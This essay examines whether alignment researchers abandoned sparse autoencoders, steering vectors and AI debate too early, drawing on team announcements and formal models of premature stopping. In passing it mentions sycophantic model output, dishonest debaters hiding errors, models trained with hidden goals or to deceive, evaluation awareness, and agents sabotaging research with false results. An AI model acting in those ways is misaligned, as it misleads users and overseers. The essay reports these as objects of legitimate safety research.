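# Overcorrection and premature abandonment after an alignment method disappoints

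## Three alignment methods and how to tell an overcorrection

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. A new alignment method often raises large hopes, and later tests often show that it achieves less. Researchers then have to decide how much more work the method deserves. They overcorrect if they cut that work by more than the evidence at the time justified, and so neglect a narrower task that the method does better, or with fewer resources, than any alternative.

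The worry about overcorrection comes up most openly with sparse autoencoders, networks that sort a language model's internal activity into a long list of features. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that a run of negative results concerned one kind of task and need not deter researchers from using these networks for another. The same question arises for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs, and for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. People dispute whether anyone gave up on any of these methods too early, and judging that takes some knowledge of how each one works.

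### Activations and linear probes

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. The list is 1,024 numbers long in Pythia-410M, a small model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running list that every layer reads and adds to. They can record all the numbers, change some while the model is running and see what it then writes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this with neuroscience, where such experiments are far harder to run.

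Activations are hard to interpret. In one small model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations rarely interfere with each other because few concepts occur in any one piece of text. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, so researchers look for these directions.

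The simplest way to find one is with a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to detect harmful requests. She collects harmful and harmless examples, records the activation vector $x$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the harmful examples and negative for the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method as a way to study a network layer by layer, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the wider family of probes and their methodological limits. Training a probe takes little compute, but the researcher has to know what she is looking for and have labelled examples of it.

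### Dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an encoder first turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Each row of $M$ is the direction of one entry in the dictionary, called a latent. The offsets $b$ come out of training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is active only when $x$ lies far enough along its direction. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the same directions $f_i$:

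$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\alpha$, which the researcher sets. This second term keeps most latents at zero on any given text.

A toy case shows why. A model has only two activations per token, and a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activation vector is (3, 4), coefficients of 3, 4 and 0 reconstruct it exactly, and so do 0, 0 and 5. The squared error is zero in both cases, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.7 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the solution with one active latent has the lower loss. The loss is lowest when the reconstruction is slightly wrong. Reducing the third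 coefficient to 4.95 gives (2.97, 3.96), with a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. Dictionaries therefore lose a little information by design, which puts them at a disadvantage against any method that works on the original activations.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations recorded from a layer of 512 neurons. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest coefficients.

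Latents don't come with names, so someone has to look at the texts on which a latent is active and guess what they have in common. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers usually have another language model do this. The model writes a description, then uses it to predict where the latent will be active on other texts. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and its actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, which the model described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so that description didn't help predict the latent's activity.

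Anthropic hoped that dictionaries would let it "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside". Others hoped for more. In a 2025 comment thread, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that many people, perhaps most, had seen dictionaries as a stepping stone to "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. A Google DeepMind researcher in the same thread listed the initial hopes as finding things nobody had thought to look for, representing them crisply and, ideally, decomposing the model's activity completely. One of these hopes can fail without the others failing, since a dictionary with blurred latents and large gaps could still reveal something its user did not expect.

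### Steering vectors

A steering vector starts from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One such question asked the model whether it would consent to a change that made it speak in more slang. They gave the model each question twice, once with the letter of each answer at the end, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ questions:

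$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( a_j^{+} - a_j^{-} \right)$$

Here $a_j^{+}$ is the activation vector for the answer that shows the behaviour and $a_j^{-}$ the one for its opposite. Since the two prompts differ only in the letter, whatever else they have in common cancels out. When the model later writes an answer, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at every token after the user's prompt, with a strength $s$ of her choice:

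$$x' = x + s\,v$$

If the activations for the two sets of answers average (2, 1) and (1, 3), the vector is their difference, (1, −2), and a strength of 2 adds (2, −4) to each token's activations. A negative strength subtracts the vector instead. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and asked Llama 2 about living on dessert alone. The model called it a great idea when the vector was added and declined to recommend the diet when it was subtracted.

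Researchers hoped steering vectors would give precise control over how much of a behaviour a model shows, beyond what written instructions or further training can do, and with very little computation. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas finetuning the model (training it further) on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. They already saw that applying a vector at large strengths makes the text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another limitation. The formula for applying a vector has no term for how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the same strength can have different results in different contexts.

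A latent in a dictionary is also a direction, and a researcher can steer a model by raising the latent's coefficient. The two methods are therefore alternatives for steering.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate works on what AI systems write rather than on their activations. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it for questions where a human could not tell a good answer from a bad one without help. Two AI systems each answer the question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can.

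Their own example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees the full case for either place. She sees one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters are strong enough, the way that path ends is evidence about the whole tree. (Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. A debater who changes her answer has lost.)

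Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They hoped that if it does hold, honesty is the best strategy and the judge gets reliable answers to questions far beyond her own ability. Buhl (2025) still pursues a more specific version of this hope. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how an AI company might use debate to train a research agent to be honest, so that the agent does not sabotage the company's research with false results.

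In both of these works, debate is a way of training a system. Once training is over, the system can answer without debating. Many experiments skip the training and have finished models argue before a judge. These experiments test whether debates help judges, but not whether training by debate makes systems honest.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judge can question the consultant before choosing, and the consultant defends the true statement in one run and the false one in another. In the paper's debates, each side gets three turns of at most 100 words. If it helps to have an opponent who points out errors, judges should do better after a debate than after a consultancy.

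### Baselines

A baseline is the simpler or less resource-intensive alternative that a method has to beat. For detecting a concept, the baseline is normally a linear probe. For changing behaviour, it is a written instruction or finetuning. Debate has two baselines, consultancy and the judge answering without help.

Interpretability researchers were slow to make such comparisons with dictionaries. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies had reported proxies such as reconstruction error, which do not show whether a dictionary is useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, set themselves the stricter test of picking a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability and seeing whether a dictionary comes close to a well-made baseline.

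Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary, with every latent clear and nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe at spotting harmful requests in new settings. If he is right, the dictionary's loss to the probe is real, but it is weak evidence about the dictionary's quality. Without further argument, the loss is also weak evidence about tasks where nobody can train a probe because nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

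### Three conditions

To show that researchers overcorrected, one has to show three things:

1. Effort on the method really fell.
2. The method has a residual use, a job in which it beats the alternatives at comparable cost.
3. The evidence at the time of the decision did not rule that use out.

Whether effort fell can be checked against what teams announced and what they went on to publish, build and maintain. Announcements need careful reading, because abandoning a method, deprioritising it and narrowing it are different. A team that abandons a method stops working on it. A team that deprioritises it gives it less effort but keeps it available, as Google DeepMind's team said in March 2025 that it was doing with dictionaries. A team that narrows a method keeps working on it but for fewer uses, so total effort may not fall at all. The DeepMind team did have work on dictionaries to cut. *Progress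 Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) lists the team's two main goals in April 2024 as scaling dictionaries to larger models and doing basic science on them. But a cut by one team doesn't show that effort fell across the field. For debate, the charge of overcorrection may fail on this test, since the work of Buhl and of Carro and colleagues shows that research on it continued through 2025 and 2026.

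Establishing a residual use takes controlled experiments or audits in which people use the method on real models. The comparison has to include the work needed before a method can be used, such as training a dictionary or labelling examples for a probe. It also matters which alternative the method beats. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that dictionaries steer much better than an earlier benchmark had indicated if researchers use labelled data to help choose the latents. The dictionaries did nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but worse than simply telling the model what to do. This strengthens the case for dictionaries, but it doesn't establish a residual use where a written instruction would work.

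The condition about evidence is the easiest to misjudge in hindsight. A 2026 result showing that a use exists doesn't show that a team should have known about it in 2025. Judging that requires the dated record, which is fairly favorable to dictionaries here. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that dictionaries failed to beat simple baselines, but added that they "cannot discount" the usefulness of dictionaries on other tasks. Smith and colleagues expected dictionaries to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures in models. Proofs can also bear on this condition. A proof that a method cannot do a job would rule out that use, while a proof that it can do the job under ideal assumptions only keeps the possibility open.

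Experiments almost never rule out every use of a method, and a team that waited for that would never stop anything. A fair charge of overcorrection therefore has to claim that the remaining use looked more worthwhile at the time than whatever the researchers turned to next. On the other side, Smith and colleagues argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they win. This is a good argument against the claim that dictionaries were a big step forward. It is weaker against a modest use in a few settings, because most searches would miss the good uses of a tool that has only a few.

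Formal models of stopping can show when a research community would tend to abandon a method too soon. That helps in judging how seriously to take the suspicion that a particular community did so, but it can't confirm it.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and persist with a method too long. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability field was "over-invested" in dictionaries. If so, some of the fall in effort was a correction, and the question is whether it went too far. Persisting too long is harder to notice than quitting too early, because a dropped method that later proves useful makes a good story, while years of work on a method that never does mostly leave behind papers. Anyone who collects only the stories will conclude that researchers always quit too early.

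## What research teams announced and what they then did

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' March 2025 post on dictionaries is the fullest record of a team cutting its work on one of these methods. It covers only one team, but it gives the team's reasons, and the team's publications over the following nine months show what it did next. The records for steering vectors and debate are less detailed.

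### Google DeepMind's decision on dictionaries

Smith and colleagues deprioritised "fundamental SAE research" (work on understanding and improving dictionaries) "for the moment", but planned to keep using dictionaries as one tool among others.

In the post's main experiment, dictionaries detected harmful requests less well than linear probes did. The team found this disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed direction over this result alone. Kantamneni and colleagues had reported similar disappointments with probing under difficult conditions, as had two other groups with steering and with unlearning (making a model forget something).

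Dictionaries also had known defects. When a latent is only weakly active, people often can't see how the text relates to it. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover, which leaves odd gaps in the general one. Latents also tend not to activate on some texts that fit their descriptions. The team doubted that anyone could fix all of these defects.

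Smith and colleagues thought the successes were too few and mostly too contrived. One involved recognising regular expressions (patterns programmers use to search text), a simple concept that a dictionary probably captures easily. The team did see "signs of life" in a few areas, including auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about collections of text.

None of these reasons is decisive, and the team said as much about the individual negative results, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited dictionaries best. It argued that so much work on dictionaries had made sense while researchers could hope they would transform the rest of interpretability, but was hard to defend once that looked unlikely. This is a good argument for doing less work on dictionaries but not for stopping altogether, and the team didn't claim that it was.

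In the post, Smith and colleagues also gave two conditions for returning to the work, either a particularly important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the core defects. They said they found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They wanted other researchers to spend less time on reconstructing activations with fewer latents and more on finding out why dictionaries fail at practical tasks. They were encouraged by Matryoshka dictionaries, a modest change to the training loss that seemed to reduce feature absorption. In the meantime, they planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and try to interpret reasoning models.

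### What the results were evidence about

Marks accepted much of the evidence but thought the team had drawn too narrow a lesson from it. In Marks's view, poor reconstruction of activations or blurred latents count against dictionaries. But if an obvious method that makes no attempt to understand the model does a job better, the job didn't need interpretability, and researchers should think less of interpretability as a whole. Marks counted most uses of linear probes among such methods, because a probe that only sorts texts into two classes is an ordinary classifier that takes activations as input.

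Marks was more careful about tasks where dictionaries had looked like the best method until someone tried a good alternative. In one exercise, teams had to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. Marks took this almost entirely as a lesson about how much one can learn from training data without interpretability. Linear probes could also find misleading patterns in a dataset, which he thought shifted credit from one interpretability technique to another.

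Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one part of his case, and that his team disagreed about how much it should count. He would have been happy if dictionaries had done slightly worse than probes, but the size of the gap bothered him because it suggested that the dictionaries hadn't found the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the March post, said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had moved to other kinds of work.

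A longer reply, apparently by Rajamanoharan, largely agreed with Marks. It compared dictionaries to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it in ways the user doesn't want. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably work better. The reply left open whether dictionaries are the best way to come up with hypotheses, since other techniques need no access to a model's activations and no expensive training beforehand.

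Marks seems only partly right about the probing result. The team also trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, and these did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information that the model had, which is a fault of the dictionary. His broader point still matters for the charge of overcorrection, because if interpretability as a whole had disappointed, moving people from dictionaries to another way of interpreting models would have been a poor response.

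The two sides also disagreed about which uses were left. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where a researcher knows what she is worried about but has no data that isolate it. For example, he and his co-authors had used a dictionary to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, without any examples labelled by gender. Someone in the thread doubted that teams would often lack such data in practice, because a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could instead put it into making the data. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, but he took this to mean that the task had been too easy, and he still thought that dictionaries might be needed for harder versions.

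### The pragmatic turn and a very large release

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Under the new approach, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it would choose problems by their importance for safety, check its progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first, whether or not the result counted as interpretability. The paper's examples included an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic used a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

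This is close to what Marks argued for, though the team also had other reasons. Models had become far more capable, and some now showed behaviours, such as evaluation awareness, that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory. Because there was more to study, part of any fall in dictionary work may have had little to do with how well dictionaries performed.

Nanda criticized his team's earlier work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out. He said the team had spent most of 2024 on dictionaries and that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year, when they were still trying to improve reconstruction scores. When they began using dictionaries for actual tasks, they found them "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than probes or steering vectors when the concept was known.

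In March the team had only speculated that the field was over-invested in dictionaries. By December, Google DeepMind was giving this as the reason for the decision. The later account is a little tidier, as people's explanations of their own past decisions tend to be, but the two agree on the main points. The doubts were also older than both accounts. Nanda (2024) had already set out to assess how well dictionaries worked and what their biggest problems were in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop talk.

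Less than three weeks after the pragmatic turn, the same team released more dictionaries than it ever had. The release, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models in five sizes, each with and without chat training. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to dictionaries but imitate what one part of a layer computes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make the release. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

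All six people who wrote the technical paper had also signed the March post. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs", even though good SAEs remained expensive to train compared with probes or steering vectors. They trained the new SAEs with the Matryoshka technique. For the chat models, they took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them a little more on conversations, as the March post had recommended. They also penalized latents that are active too often, an idea the team had described in March but had not thoroughly checked.

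Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* nevertheless repeated that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. A team can release tools while doing less fundamental research on them, but the line between the two is hard to draw. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, had told the team in March that he was confused about what "fundamental SAE research" meant. The team had cut back if one counts only new scientific questions about dictionaries, but might well have done the opposite if one counts computing power.

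The team's members also kept supervising work with dictionaries. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (August 2025), whose two supervisors appear to be Smith and Nanda, used dictionaries to explore collections of text, for instance by finding how two datasets differ. The March post had left open this kind of use. Google DeepMind mostly narrowed its work on dictionaries, though it did cut back on one kind of research.

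Other organisations also kept working on dictionaries. In May 2026, Decode Research released dictionaries for Gemma 4, which can be browsed on the website Neuronpedia (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called dictionaries "a valuable tool" and included a new variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

Some of the qualifications got lost outside the team. Dan Hendrycks, in a passage quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, criticised Anthropic's focus on dictionaries and cited DeepMind's decision and its probing result as evidence against them. The title of agarriga's blog post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, kept both the disappointment and the remaining promise. If anyone overcorrected, it may have been readers who heard that DeepMind had given up on dictionaries and made their own plans accordingly, but neither post shows that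 anyone changed projects.

### The Gemini steering project

Another Google DeepMind group did stop working on steering vectors. Kurzeja and a colleague had been training them for Gemini models, mainly to make the models' answers more truthful. Instead of averaging differences between activations, their method, BiDPO, trains the vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes that answer less likely.

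On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors looked good. They raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 16 percentage points. Putting 256 worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4. An internal client also strongly preferred the steered model to one with written instructions. Then the second version of Gemini 1.5 arrived. These are the approximate scores on the multiple-choice questions for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two models they tested:

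| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 75% | 75% |
| Steering vector | 91% | 93% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 79% | 95% |
| LoRA finetuning | 92% | at least 95% |

The vector did about as well as before, but the new model was much better at learning from examples, so the baseline overtook the vector. The client also changed its mind and now strongly preferred written instructions. LoRA beat the vector too, and it avoids the longer, more expensive requests that come with putting 256 examples in the prompt.

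One of the early gains, an apparent improvement on a second test of truthfulness, came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. The researchers also concluded that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, so it is hard to say what either the early gains or the later defeat showed about truthfulness.

Kurzeja and his colleague called the result "largely negative" and ended the project, though it was tempting to carry on. They credited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been sceptical and had predicted this outcome better than they had. A comment under their post, evidently by one of them, describes how painful it was to admit losing a bet and how much easier things became afterwards.

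This does not look like an overcorrection. The researchers stopped because methods that needed fewer resources or were equally convenient did the particular job better, and they still saw targeted uses for steering. They remained interested in vectors that act only under certain conditions, which might avoid the damage a permanent vector does to other abilities. The decision also had little effect on steering research elsewhere. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues presented a related way of training vectors and claimed it made steering competitive with prompting. Even at Google DeepMind, the interpretability team listed steering among the simple methods researchers should try first.

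### Debate after 2020

No team published an equivalent of the March 2025 post for debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, while they were at OpenAI. In December 2020, Christiano and Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that nobody can locate the error. By early 2021, Irving, Christiano and Amodei had all left OpenAI. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where he turned to other approaches.

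Although OpenAI's researchers seem to have dropped debate after a discouraging result, people change jobs for many reasons, and Irving kept working on the method after he left. At DeepMind he published a new theoretical version of debate in 2023 with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and in 2024 other researchers there ran experiments with weaker AI models as judges. A group at New York University had been testing debate with human judges since 2022. Irving later moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he, Buhl and others wrote the 2025 safety case sketch.

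OpenAI returned to a related idea in 2024, when its researchers trained a large model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Like debate, this method relies on a weaker judge, but no second system argues the other side. So effort on debate probably fell at OpenAI after 2020, while research on it continued elsewhere, partly through one of its inventors.

### What announcements leave out

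None of these teams published how many people worked on a method, or for how many hours, before and after the team's decision. An announcement describes what a team intends to do, and teams usually make one only when they think the change is worth explaining. Work that ends because someone leaves or a project runs out of time often ends unannounced, so a collection of announcements will overrepresent deliberate decisions like DeepMind's.

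Papers are a slow check on this. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* appeared at NeurIPS late in 2025, and ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Rajamanoharan as a co-author. That was well after the announcement he had co-written, but he and his co-authors may have done much of the work before it. Anyone who looked only at the conference programme would date the cut months too late or miss it entirely.

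The 2026 papers by Peng and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Carro and colleagues show that the field didn't abandon any of the three methods outright. But they don't show how much effort fell, because AI safety research has been growing, and a method can lose much of its share of researchers while the number of papers about it rises.

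## Why a research community may stop too early

A team that stops working on a method also stops producing evidence about it, so if it gave up because of a run of bad luck, it may never find out. Researchers in economics, organisation theory and the philosophy of science have built formal models of this error, and in some of them a group abandons a good option even though everyone reasons sensibly.

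### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that ordinary learning from experience can make people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, a common pattern usually attributed to temperament or culture. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

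Suppose someone repeats choices that turn out well and avoids those that turn out badly. If an option's early results are better than its average, she keeps choosing it, and later results correct her estimate. If its early results are worse than its average, she avoids it, so she gets no more results and her estimate stays too low. This asymmetry requires only that she learns about an option by choosing it and that her choices depend on past results.

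People are most likely to give up too early on risky options. If one option always pays 50 and another pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, both are worth 50 on average, but half the people who try the second get nothing the first time and may never go back. People also give up too early on new options, because they tend to do badly at something before they have practised it.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, because an early failure then counts for less. But learning this way also makes people persist with options that really are bad.

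A team may also cut back on a disappointing method without abandoning it, as Google DeepMind's team did with dictionaries in March 2025. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when people choose a disappointing option less often rather than dropping it. A low estimate leads to fewer new results, so people correct it less than they would correct a high one. Deprioritising a method therefore only partly protects against a mistaken verdict.

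### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any real project. A new method succeeds in 60% of trials, and the known alternative is worth 50%. The team doesn't know the 60% figure. It starts with a uniform prior, which means that it considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its estimate is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

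This is below 50% exactly when failures outnumber successes. The team drops the method once failures outnumber successes by $k$.

Take $k = 1$, and let $r$ be the chance that the team ever drops the method. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the team stops. Otherwise the tally is one success ahead and has to fall by two for the team to stop. It falls by one at some point with probability $r$, so it falls by two with probability $r^2$. Therefore

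$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The answer is 2/3, because a method that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of never falling behind. For larger $k$ the tally has to fall $k$ times, which gives $(2/3)^k$.

A more patient team also takes longer to abandon a poor method. If the method's true success rate is only 40%, each trial moves the tally an average of 0.2 towards the stopping point, so the team takes an average of $k/0.2 = 5k$ trials to stop.

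| Lead of failures at which the team stops ($k$) | Chance of ever dropping a 60% method | Average trials before dropping a 40% method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 15 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 |

An impatient team whose first trial fails stops with an estimate of 33% for a method that works 60% of the time, and it never corrects that estimate because it runs no more trials. A team with $k = 5$ is much less likely to abandon a good method, but it runs 25 trials on a bad one instead of 5. If each trial is a research project lasting several months, the 20 extra trials add up to years of work.

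### When stopping is rational

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a team may make this error even if it weighs all the costs properly. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces slot machines with unknown rates of payout and can learn about each one only by playing it. Rothschild's gambler is a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, chooses from a limited list of prices, and cares more about profits now than later. Even with the best possible policy, the seller may settle on the wrong price forever, because experiments cost money and at some point what the seller expects to learn from another one is no longer worth the cost.

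In the earlier illustration, the team's estimate after one failure is 1/3, so another trial yields 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 fewer successes in expectation than the known alternative. If that trial succeeds, the estimate rises to 1/2, and one more trial is expected to do as well as the alternative. Two successes in a row have a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and would raise the estimate to 60%, a gain of 1/10 for every later use. Trying the method again, and once more if it succeeds, is therefore worthwhile only if the team expects more than ten later uses. A team that expects only two or three is right to stop, even though the method is better.

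Losing a good method therefore doesn't prove overcorrection. But a team that considers only its own future use of a method ignores how others might use it. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the person who tries a doubtful option takes the risk and the whole group benefits from the result. *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models agents who each make a short series of choices, much like a doctoral student with three papers to write. Each agent has a reason to explore within its own series, but the group typically explores too little, and its losses keep growing in proportion to time.

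### How sharing results can spread an error

Zollman (2007) modeled a group of scientists who share results while choosing between two methods. Method A is known to work half the time. Method B works with probability $0.5 + f$, but the scientists know only that its rate is either $0.5 + f$ or $0.5 - f$. In each round, every scientist tries the method she thinks is better $n$ times, then uses Bayes's rule to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Since A's success rate is already known, only trials of B provide new information. Once every scientist prefers A, no one tests B anymore, and the group stays with the worse method.

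Zollman compared simulated groups in which every scientist sees everyone's results with rings in which each scientist sees only her own and her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings were more likely to agree on the better method. In a connected group, everyone sees a misleading batch of results, and it can turn them all away from the better method. In a ring, only the scientist who got the results and her two neighbours see them, so the others may keep testing that method.

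Suppose ten teams each run one trial of the 60% method, pool their results, and all drop the method if failures outnumber successes. The chance of this in the first round alone is 17%. If they instead keep separate tallies and each stops at $k = 1$, the chance that all ten ever drop it is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%. On average, though, almost seven of the ten do drop it, and they will return only if they eventually hear from the others, so slow communication protects the group as long as results do get through.

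Zollman modeled a very hard problem. B worked with probability 0.501, and each batch had 1,000 trials, so about 46% of batches would contain fewer than 500 successes and point the wrong way. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of values. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when B's rate was 0.51 and vanished at 0.525. The advantage was larger with less data per batch and smaller in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original rates, fully connected groups settled on B in 99.12% of runs and rings in 100%, but rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for fully connected groups.

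Rosenstock and colleagues also thought it odd to tell scientists to share less just when good data are scarce. They preferred stubborn or curious scientists who keep testing both options, or shared standards for how much data to collect before reaching a verdict. But scientists can be too stubborn. When Zollman later gave his scientists very strong initial opinions and few colleagues to hear from, many groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

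In his 2025 review, Zollman agrees that diversity matters only when the problem is difficult and that preserving it delays consensus. He also cites several experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members saw less of one another's results.

His example is the stomach ulcer. In the usual account, a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer in the 1950s found no bacteria in the human stomach, and researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. Decades later, other researchers discovered this bacterium, which is the main cause of the disease. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) also calls the abandonment premature, but re-examines whether Palmer's study was the primary reason for it.

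Alignment research has some of the features that make Zollman's effect more likely. The field is small, large experiments are expensive, and many researchers read the same few forums. The effect is also more likely when the methods being compared are close in quality, and it is less clear that alignment methods are. The gap between dictionaries and probes that bothered Nanda was large, and fast communication does little harm when a large gap makes the better method easy to identify.

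### Where the models fit alignment research badly

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but alignment experiments often are not. If five teams test the same publicly released dictionaries on the same language model, a defect in those dictionaries will affect all five results, so five failures would be closer to one failure than to five. A community that counts them separately will stop sooner than it should, and raising $k$ will protect it less than the formula $(2/3)^k$ implies.

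Researchers also improve methods between trials, which gamblers cannot do with slot machines. A researcher who works out why a dictionary failed can train a better one, and the old failure is then weaker evidence about the new version. This is a reason for someone to keep testing. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil argue in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that a group is slower to learn that circumstances have changed when everyone takes the best current action. But the alternatives improve too, as they did in the Gemini steering project, where more patience would only have wasted more effort.

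A team that has cut back its work on a method can also learn from others, as Google DeepMind's team did from the work on Matryoshka dictionaries. In the bandit models, a method that nobody uses yields no evidence, but none of the three alignment methods has gone entirely unused.

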